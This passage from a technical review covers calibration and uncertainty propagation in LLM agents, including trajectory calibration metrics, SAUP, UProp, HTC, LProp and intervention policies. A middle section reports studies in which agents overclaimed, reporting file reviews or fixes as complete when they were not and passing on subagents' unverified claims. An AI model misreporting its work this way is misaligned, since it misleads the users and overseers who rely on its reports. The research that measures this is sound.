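When an agent states its run confidence many times, the ordinary ECE needs adapting. Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A checkpoint is any point at which the agent states its run confidence. Each of these numbers is paired with the final outcome of the run, and the calculation then follows the usual pattern:

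TC-ECE = sum over bins of (checkpoints in bin ÷ all checkpoints) × |average run confidence − share of checkpoints from successful runs|

A run with six checkpoints counts six times, but all six share one outcome, so margins of error have to come from resampling whole runs.

Combining all the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 cases and states 60% confidence in success at steps 1 and 5. Fifty cases are simple, finish before step 5 and all succeed. The other 50 reach step 5, and 20 of them succeed. At step 1 the agent is underconfident by 10 points, because 70 of the 100 runs will succeed. At step 5 it is overconfident by 20 points, because only 40% of the remaining runs will. Of all 150 checkpoints, 90 belong to successful runs. That is 60%, the same as the stated confidence, so the TC-ECE is zero.

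The remedy is to report a signed gap for each step:

signed gap at step t = average run confidence at step t − success rate of the runs that reach step t

Lin and colleagues measured the calibration of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on 300 HotpotQA questions with up to six steps each. The TC-ECE was 0.125, but the signed calibration gap rose steadily from −0.166 (underconfidence) at step 1 to +0.320 (overconfidence) at step 6.

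The published success rates suggest that this drift arose because the success rate fell while the model's confidence barely changed. All 300 runs reached step 1, and 66% of them succeeded, so the model's average confidence there must have been about 49%. Only 15 runs reached step 6, and 13% of those succeeded, which puts average confidence at about 45%.

The same pattern of growing overconfidence appeared in all four of the combinations of model and task that Lin and colleagues tested.

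| Model and task | Success rate | Signed gap, early | Signed gap, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model among them, answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was overconfident at every step, and its TC-ECE was twice as high (0.248). Its figure for late steps is based on only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Llama's confidence rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to over 83% in the last ten, even though nearly all the runs still going by then would fail.

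The worst step's ECE is a poor substitute for the signed gap because few runs last long, which makes the late figures noisy, and noise inflates ECE. In a simulation using the HotpotQA experiment's checkpoints, a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step typically had a worst-step ECE 2.2 times its TC-ECE. Recalibration that ignores the step can also mislead. One curve fitted to all of Qwen's checkpoints cut TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

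Step confidence, the probability an agent assigns to one action being right, can be too low. Both ALFWorld models were underconfident about their individual actions at all 50 steps but badly overconfident about finishing the task. An engineer who has checked the accuracy of one estimate therefore still knows little about the accuracy of the other.

Although the models were underconfident on average, they were highly confident in their first mistakes. Among runs with at least one wrong action, the first came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and the average stated confidence in that action was 86% and 84%. For Qwen this was higher than usual, since its gaps imply an average of less than 78% over the first ten steps. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to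 succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the mistake.

### Forecasting from the step number

If long runs usually fail, a forecaster can predict outcomes well by counting steps. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a run's success from the number of steps taken so far, and compared its predictions with the agent's stated confidence that the run would succeed.

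| Task and model | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Agent | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Agent | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Agent | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence on every measure. Runs of the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and 97% succeeded, while runs of the hardest took 46 steps and 13.5% succeeded, so an agent still working at step 40 was probably going to fail. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better and the step number gave better probabilities, but neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.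 Gemini's HotpotQA runs were so short and similar that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated confidence ranked them better but was much worse calibrated than the step number.

The comparison of probabilities isn't quite fair to the agents, because the regression learned from past outcomes and they didn't. AUROC is less affected, but it compares checkpoints from different steps, and a failed run in ALFWorld contributes up to 50 of them. If a model's confidence rises as it works, its highest numbers will come mostly from long, failing runs. This probably explains much of Llama's 0.293, which is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Llama may not rank runs the wrong way round when they are compared at the same step.

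*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* evaluates an agent's confidence over only the first few steps, where a forecast from the step number is no better than chance. It also compares repeated attempts at the same task, so that the agent gets no credit for recognising hard tasks. Before any of the paper's training, a small Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.68 over its first three steps on the 45 ALFWorld training tasks, so its early confidence contained some information about how that particular attempt would end.

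A fair forecast based on run length can count only the steps taken so far. On HotpotQA, adding the run's final length raised the regression's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but that length is unknown until the run ends. The product of step confidences can also depend on length, because each extra factor below 1 lowers it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by replacing the real confidences with random numbers, and found a length effect on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a small one on another benchmark, REAL.

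### Whether newer models do better

Models have improved a great deal since the coding studies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence after finishing. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, a customer-service test, but not on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The same team's online summary, *Key Findings* on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, describes the results as "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which slightly understates the improvement on τ-bench.

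An agent's calibration can improve just because it succeeds more often, even if it gets no better at judging its own runs. If an agent states 90% confidence after every run, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40 when half its runs succeed and 0.05 when 85% do. In both cases its confidence is the same after every run, so it can't be used to tell failures from successes. Rising success rates may account for some of the improvement in calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found.

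Mistakes in the tests also affect measured calibration. An earlier study had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent that solves such a task and says so looks overconfident because the benchmark marks it wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, calibration improved for most agents. The remaining 26 tasks are a small sample for measuring discrimination, particularly for a strong model that rarely fails. The AUROC formula in their paper also gives no credit for ties, so an agent that always stated 95% confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5. If their code follows the formula, it understates discrimination for models that reuse the same few confidence values.

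Other measurements are hard to compare because each uses different tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found GPT-5.1, from late 2025, overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) asked the newer GPT-5.5 whether command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench were feasible, and the model's ECE was 0.19.

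The best result for stated confidence comes from long research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked several measures of uncertainty in runs of at least 11 steps, across five models and three benchmarks. Every measure predicted failure poorly until the run was 80% to 90% complete. At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study. An agent that has just finished a search may have a good idea of whether it found solid evidence, whereas a reviewer reading a patch has to work out what the code will do.

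Some of that 0.85 could reflect how hard the tasks were rather than how each run went. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that reached 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified using only fixed properties of each task, before any agent had started. Recognising hard tasks can help a shop decide which refund requests to pass to staff, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular attempt went wrong and another might succeed.

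Current models often submit faulty code as finished. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. Agents submitted their work when they considered a request done, and hidden tests then checked it. The share of requests that failed ranged from 16% for Opus 5.5 to 34% for Opus 4.8. The agents weren't asked for the probability that their work was correct, but they had considered every failed request done. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, also reviewed completed code and judged whether it was correct. They were right 53% of the time.

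When a request started from code containing these unnoticed mistakes, it failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when it started from the human developers' code. Cuadron and Gupta also had models build on agent-written code that had passed the tests, and their success rate was within four points of the rate on human code. The harm came from the uncaught errors rather than from agents writing code that is hard to extend.

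### Reports of work that was never done

Suppose the refund agent writes "I checked the courier's log" when it never opened the log. That statement is false whether or not the refund is correct, and the record of the agent's tool calls proves it. Stating 95% confidence in a refund that turns out to be wrong is a different fault, since one wrong refund doesn't show that the 95% was too high. Recalibration can't correct the statement about the log, because the agent gave no probability to adjust.

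Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) call this overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, and their definition does not depend on whether the agent meant to deceive. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's context window, so every task was feasible. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 and the Claude 5 family, completed 1,140 runs. The researchers used tool calls to identify which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

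In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It reported 52.8% of these incomplete reviews as complete and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, so about four in five were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely reported an incomplete review as complete (10%) but usually didn't mention what it had skipped (66%).

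The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew there was more to check.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and scattered the evidence because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Another Claude model judged what each report claimed, but it did not judge which files the agent had opened.

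Training may encourage false reports, much as exam grading encourages guessing. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent that admits to skipping files may score lower than one that claims to have covered them all. OverclaimBench didn't test this explanation. OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Among incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6% were still misleading.

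More capable models within a family weren't more honest about gaps in their work, and a recent example suggests that this is still true. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known labeling problems remained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed less, but it reported the one bug it had fixed and said what it couldn't fix without the original data.

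In a chain, another agent often reads such a report. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews in which they required or banned delegation to subagents, which are helper agents that each handle part of the job. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A subagent's false claim then reaches the user as plain fact, with no stated probability for anyone to correct.

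## Carrying uncertainty from one step to the next

Suppose the refund agent's order-finding step assigns a 55% probability to the newer of two kettle orders and 45% to the older one. The policy step needs a single order number, so the agent passes on only the newer one. It would have passed on the same number if it had been 99% confident. The policy step therefore applies the refund rules the same way in both cases, as though someone had confirmed the order.

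*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss of uncertainty its name. An uncertain decision reaches the next step as a complete tool call or a correctly filled-in field, and that format makes it easier to trust. The same thing happened to the averaged incomes in Robodebt.

The next step can still run its own checks, and might search again if the order date doesn't fit the email. But a single order number doesn't show that a second kettle order had nearly as much support.

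In a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, Shi and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and measured the model's uncertainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. They then tried to predict that uncertainty from information the model might pass to a second agent. Predictions from the answer alone, a confidence score or a written description of the doubt were all less accurate than predictions from the model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes before it writes. The test shows that handoffs lose information about uncertainty, but not that a second agent would make better decisions with that information, because the researchers predicted the first model's uncertainty and not whether its answer was right.

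The paper also reports that adding an uncertainty signal to the handoff made the receiving model less overconfident, for every model tested. A general warning could have the same effect, much as telling a reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence in both good and bad patches.

A percentage alone is a poor substitute for the lost detail. A score of 55% signals that the policy step should be careful, but it leaves out the other order and the reason for the doubt. A note that the customer bought two kettles, with a 55% probability for one order and 45% for the other, would give the next step enough information to ask her which one broke.

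### Counting the same evidence twice

Passing probabilities along helps only if the next step combines them correctly. Suppose three reviewers check whether the shop owes a refund. Each is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the odds are even before they start. All three say yes. Then

odds that yes is right = chance that all three are right ÷ chance that all three are wrong

If the reviewers' errors are independent, the odds that all three are right rather than all wrong are 0.8³ ÷ 0.2³ = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the reviewers always make the same errors, the second and third reviews add no information, so the odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 to 1, or 80%.

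Even occasional copying can greatly increase the chance of a wrong payment. Suppose the three share a single judgement in a fifth of cases and judge independently in the rest. Their unanimous yes is then right 92.5% of the time instead of 98.5%, so the chance of a wrong payment rises fivefold, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Engineers met this problem in networks of sensors. Two radar stations, A and B, might each locate a ship with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 metres, with the errors independent of each other. B averages its own estimate with A's, correctly calculates that the error falls to 7.1 metres, and sends the result back. If A treats B's report as new evidence and combines it with its own estimate, it calculates an error of 5.8 metres. The actual error is 7.5 metres, because A's measurement now has two thirds of the weight in the combined estimate. Every further exchange lowers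 the calculated error again, even though there are no new measurements and no weighted average of the original two can have an error below 7.1 metres.

A station could avoid this by tracking which measurements went into each report, but that is hard in a large network where data travels by many routes. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method called covariance intersection, which doesn't need such a record. For two estimates a and b with error variances A and B, the combined estimate c and its variance C are

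1/C = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

c = C × (ω × a/A + (1 − ω) × b/B)

ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses to make C small. The standard formula for independent estimates gives each estimate a weight of 1, whereas the weights here, ω and 1 − ω, add up to 1. Julier and Uhlmann proved that if neither input understates its own error, the combined estimate won't either, however the two errors are related.

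With two equally good estimates of a single distance, the stated error stays at 10 metres even if the estimates agree. The method helps when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one station is accurate to 1 metre east to west and 10 metres north to south, and the other is the reverse. (In two dimensions, A and B are matrices and 1/A is the inverse of A.) Covariance intersection gives an error of 1.4 metres in both directions, compared with 1.0 metres if the errors are assumed to be independent.

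This caution makes the method less accurate than it could be when the estimates are independent. The method also relies on accurate uncertainty estimates for its inputs. If a sensor's reported error is too small, or an agent reports 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time, that overconfidence carries into the result.

The same idea applies to the reviewers. Averaging their log-odds instead of adding them turns three verdicts at 80% into a joint verdict at 80%. For three reviewers like these, 80% is the lowest accuracy a unanimous verdict can have, however their errors are related.

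### When language models agree

Language models share much of their training data, so their errors are far from independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that among more than 350 models, two that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Their paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also used questions with three wrong options each, on which two wrong models choosing at random would match a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models matched on 97% of their shared errors.

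When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same developer, had similar size and architecture, or were more accurate. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the effect of accuracy, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. If the effect is real, replacing three weak reviewers with three strong ones improves each review but makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

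More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that when several of the models it tested got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote.

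The paper's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer rests on at least one of the 15 models being right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Agents that start with different answers can come to agree through discussion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls it false consensus when a group settles on a wrong conclusion, and traces it to shared models and conformity. According to *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), conformity does more harm than good. Peers who agree on a wrong answer are more likely to mislead a model that was right than peers who agree on a right answer are to correct one that was wrong. Labelling a peer as an authority made models more likely to follow it, whether or not it was right.

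Reviewers can also share a mistake because they read the same input. If the order-finding step recorded the wrong order, three reviewers from three different developers will all correctly find that it is eleven months old, but their agreement is not evidence that it is the right order.

One way to correct for dependence is to estimate how many independent votes a set of votes is worth. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the average of n votes whose errors have correlation ρ is as precise as the average of

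n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 15 votes are worth about four, and no number of votes is worth more than five. For discussions, Lin and colleagues describe a method that intervenes in the exchange and sees which votes change. It discounts those votes as derived from someone else's. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) merges arguments that repeat one another and then examines the points where the remaining ones diverge, so that ten copies of a bad argument count once.

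### SAUP: weighting steps by the situation

Agreement between reviewers and the individual steps of a run both provide evidence about the run. Several methods try to combine the evidence from the steps to estimate whether the run succeeded. The product rule treats all steps alike, but a doubtful step matters more if the agent has already gone wrong.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give such steps more weight. Their method first calculates each step's uncertainty from the token probabilities of the agent's reasoning and action. A small language model then measures two distances: how far the run has strayed from the question, and how poorly each tool result fits the action that produced it. Larger distances mean a larger weight, and the method combines the steps as

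run uncertainty = √(average over steps of (weight × step uncertainty)²)

Squaring gives large values more influence. Suppose the refund agent's four steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With equal weights, the combined uncertainty is 0.35. If the database returns an order that doesn't fit the email and the second step's weight doubles, the result rises to 0.62. These scores have no fixed scale, so they can rank runs but need a recalibration map to be read as probabilities.

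In the full version, people label steps in example runs as on course, moderately off course or far off course. A statistical model learns to infer those states from the distances and sets the weights accordingly.

Zhao and colleagues tested two models from the Llama 3 family and GPT-4o on three sets of questions that the agent could research online. Across the nine combinations, AUROC averaged 0.668 with equal weights, 0.726 with weights taken directly from the distances, and 0.735 with the full version. The hand labelling added less than 0.01. Most of the gain from weighting came from the 229 questions taken from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning.

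The weights may not carry over to agents that act. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on simulated customer service and other tool tasks. They adapted SAUP instead of reproducing it because their runs had a different format and no labelled states. On the three customer-service datasets, the better of their two adaptations averaged an AUROC of 0.434, which is worse than guessing. The probability of the agent's last action or message, used alone, scored 0.53, which is barely better than guessing.

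The distances also miss some errors, such as an order for the wrong kettle. The order fits both the question and the search that found the kettle, so the weight on that step stays low. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* replaces the distances with hand-set weights for different kinds of action, and also uses signals from a commercial model's interface.

### UProp: separating inherited uncertainty

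A step's result can be uncertain even when the step is certain given its input. Suppose the agent considers the two kettle orders equally likely to be the right one. The policy step will definitely approve a refund for the newer order and refuse one for the older, so its own uncertainty is zero. But the customer still has a 50% chance of getting her money, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it inherited from the previous step.

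Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, write this as

total uncertainty of a step = its own uncertainty + mutual information with earlier decisions

Mutual information measures how much knowing one decision reduces the uncertainty about another. Here, knowing the order removes all uncertainty about the refund, so the mutual information is the full bit.

Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean following every alternative at every step, or 100,000 paths for five steps with ten alternatives each. UProp instead samples ten complete runs. At each step of a run, it draws ten possible actions and continues with one, so five steps require about 500 sampled actions in total. It then uses a simple text comparison to measure how much the ten alternatives at earlier steps differ from the chosen action, and estimates the inherited uncertainty from those differences.

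That shortcut ignores whether the earlier alternatives changed what came next. The later step's probabilities cancel out in the derivation, so the estimate depends only on how varied the earlier alternatives were. If the agent could search by email address or by surname and either search would find the same order, UProp still counts the difference as inherited uncertainty.

On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best simple method, which averages each step's own uncertainty over the same samples. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. When Duan and colleagues removed the inherited uncertainty from UProp, its AUROC on the Linux tasks fell by 4 to 7 points, to an average of 0.718. That is lower than the simple method's score, even though both measure only the steps' own uncertainty, so UProp's 2.3-point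 gain over the simple method is a fairer measure of what inherited uncertainty adds.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration: learning from past runs

Neither SAUP nor UProp learns how often runs succeed. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with a method they call Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). They take the token probabilities from a finished run and reduce them to 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps, and the run's overall shape, such as how many steps it took. A logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers x into a probability:

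run confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)))

The weights w and the offset b come from runs with known outcomes, about 500 for most datasets. A version that sets many of the weights to zero usually worked best. The table compares this version with the agent's stated confidence.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
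| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC removed nearly all of the calibration error but hardly improved the ranking of runs, probably because it learned how rarely the agent succeeds on that exam. In another of the paper's experiments, a version trained on MMLU-Pro, a different set of exam questions, ranked the runs just as well (AUROC 0.645) but had an ECE of 0.504. This supports the explanation, since training on labelled runs from the exam itself corrected the level of confidence without making HTC any better at telling good runs from bad.

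Platt scaling, a simpler correction, might have come close to HTC on this exam, but the paper doesn't report it. The paper's recalibrated baselines use temperature scaling, which left an ECE of about 0.43, probably because, unlike Platt scaling, it can't lower confidence below 50%. On the other two sets of questions, HTC did improve the ranking by about 10 points, which recalibration alone would not do.

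Zhang and colleagues also trained one calibrator on seven datasets and applied it to the GAIA tasks without using any GAIA runs. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

How well a calibrator transfers depends on the tasks. One trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA, but on GPQA its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA.

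### LProp: passing on the rival answers

SAUP, UProp and HTC all produce one score for a run. None of them tells the next step what else might be true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, address the handoff itself. The first step passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed copy of the hidden states behind it. When new evidence arrives, the receiving step updates the weights:

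new weight ∝ ((1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from the new evidence) × exp(adjustment)

It then scales the weights so they add up to 1. Small trained networks set the adjustment for each candidate, while the language model stays unchanged. On tasks with more than two answers, these networks also set α, the balance between old and new evidence.

A recorded example from a statistics question shows the weights moving. The first draft favoured D, but the correct answer was B.

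| Evidence so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 91.6% |
| Plus a separate derivation | 0.5% | 76.9% | 0.9% | 21.7% |
| Plus a check of the derivation | 0.7% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 11.2% |

A handoff containing only "D, 92%" would have left the next step with no record that B was the main alternative. Shi and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate a recovery, so it isn't typical. The method also can't recover an answer that was never on the list, so if the order-finding step misses the right order, later evidence can't add it.

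The main tests used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four kinds of question. The researchers split each question's evidence, giving one part to the first step and only the rest to the receiving step. LProp had the highest AUROC and the best answers in all eight combinations of model and question type. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Qwen3-8B with LProp answered 83.1% correctly with an AUROC of 0.796. With UProp the figures were 78.7% and 0.558, and with SAUP they were 76.3% and 0.590.

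The comparison favours LProp. LProp was trained on 4,096 labelled questions for BoolQ and 512 for each of the other tasks, while SAUP and UProp ran without training. Those two methods don't revise answers, so the researchers showed the agent its uncertainty score and let it reconsider once. The score could therefore describe an answer that the agent later changed.

A second set of tests, all on Qwen3-8B, gives a better idea of what a handoff needs to contain. The table totals the results across the four tasks (2,306 questions).

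| What the first step passed on | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and weights only | 1,548 | 1,625 | 77 |
| A text summary of up to 128 tokens | 1,548 | 1,716 | 168 |
| Answers, weights and hidden states | 1,548 | 1,751 | 203 |

The weights alone produced less than half of the gain, while a short written summary of the evidence produced more than 80% of it, which is encouraging for engineers who can't see inside the models they use. The full method corrected 289 wrong answers but also changed 86 right ones to wrong.

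### Costs, labels and access

| Method | Extra computation | Labels | Access to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | A small model compares texts at each step | Hand-labelled steps, for the full version | Token probabilities | Ranking score |
| UProp | Ten runs with ten samples per step | None | Token probabilities | Ranking score |
| HTC | Almost none | About 500 runs with known outcomes | Token probabilities | Probability of success |
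| LProp | The model reads new evidence and small networks update the weights | 512 to 4,096 answered questions | Hidden states | Revised answer and its probability |

In their own comparison, Shi and colleagues found that LProp processed 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. Token counts leave out the computation used in training and don't translate directly into time or memory. LProp needs access to hidden states, so it can't be used with models that a company can reach only through a commercial interface. Many of those interfaces also don't provide the token probabilities that the other three methods use.

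Bouchard and Chauhan tested two simpler options that need neither. One asks the model, after the run, how likely it is to have succeeded. The other runs the task three more times and checks whether the agent used the same set of tools. Asking takes much less computation, since it adds one call instead of three runs. For each combination of model and dataset, they took the best result within each family of methods. The average AUROC of these best results was 0.691 for self-assessment, 0.705 for comparing actions and 0.628 for token probabilities. Picking the best result inflates all three figures, probably most for token probabilities, which had the most variants to choose from. In eight of the 20 combinations, fewer than 20 runs had the rarer outcome, so many of the figures for individual combinations are very uncertain.

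Each method would have a different limitation on long tasks. On a run of 200 steps, UProp's default settings would require about 20,000 sampled actions. HTC would take almost no compute to apply, but someone would first have to collect and grade hundreds of long runs. LProp requires a short list of possible answers, which a large software project doesn't have. SAUP's compute requirements are acceptable, but its best results come from questions that an agent answers after a few searches.

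The original tests of these four methods cover mostly question answering, with some Linux and GAIA tasks, and use models no newer than 2025. In LProp's tests, the receiving step usually got only two rounds of new evidence. None of the four methods' tests includes this autumn's frontier models or work that would take a skilled person a full day.

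## Using uncertainty to decide when to proceed, check, ask or stop

A confidence estimate is useful only if it changes what an agent does. The simplest rule is the cost-based cut-off described earlier: the agent acts if its confidence is above the cut-off and holds back otherwise. That works for a single decision with one alternative, but during a run the refund agent could also search again, ask the customer or pass the case to staff. The value of each option depends on what the agent has already done and what it can still undo.

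### The gain from intervening

Lin and colleagues, following a 2026 paper called *Calibration Is Not Control*, compare these options by what each would change:

gain from intervening = expected utility with the intervention − expected utility of continuing

Utility is the value of the outcome, in whatever units the shop uses. Suppose the refund agent estimates an 80% chance that it has the right order, and that estimate is accurate. A correct refund is worth 1 point. Asking the customer always identifies the right order, but the delay subtracts 0.5 points.

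If the shop refunds in store credit, it can reverse a mistake. Cancelling the wrong credit and issuing the right one loses 1 point, so a mistaken refund ends up worth 0. If the shop pays by bank transfer, it can't get the money back, and a wrong payment loses 9 points.

| Situation | Continue | Ask the customer | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to issue store credit | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
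| About to send a bank transfer | −1.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Bank transfer already sent | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The chance of a mistake is 20% in all three rows, so a cut-off on risk would treat them alike. But asking is worthwhile only before the bank transfer, because asking afterwards loses half a point and changes nothing. Lin and colleagues show that a cut-off on risk is enough when holding back is the only alternative and always has the same value, as in Chow's rule.

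Help has to be well timed, as well as based on an accurate judgment that the agent needs it. Waiting may provide more evidence of that need, but the last chance to help may pass. Oh and colleagues make a similar point about a flight-booking agent, which should ask about dates and budget early and book once the answers are enough to choose a flight.

One method for choosing what to ask, described by Lin and colleagues, is to pick the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants. If the customer has bought two kettles, asking which one broke removes one bit of uncertainty, while asking for her address removes none if both went to the same place. But if both kettles cost the same and qualify for the same refund, even asking which one broke isn't worthwhile, because the answer wouldn't change the payment.

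A shop can also limit the damage without estimating the agent's confidence in each case. It could let the agent issue store credit freely but require a staff member to release any bank transfer. Lin and colleagues call this kind of restriction capability gating, and it still works when the agent is confidently wrong.

### When interruptions do harm

In the example, asking the customer did no harm apart from its cost, but real interruptions can also derail a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained a small critic model to predict at each step whether the run would fail. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

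The effect depends on three rates. Let f be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that the critic rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

This is positive only when

f > d ÷ (r + d)

If interruptions fix 30% of the refund agent's runs that would have failed and ruin 10% of those that would have succeeded, they help only when more than 25% of runs would otherwise fail. For an agent that would fail 20% of the time, they lower the success rate from 80% to 78%.

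The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out steps, although those steps came from only 21 tasks. The table compares each agent's success rate without the critic to its rate under the best of four versions of the intervention.

| Task | Agent | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% |
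| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

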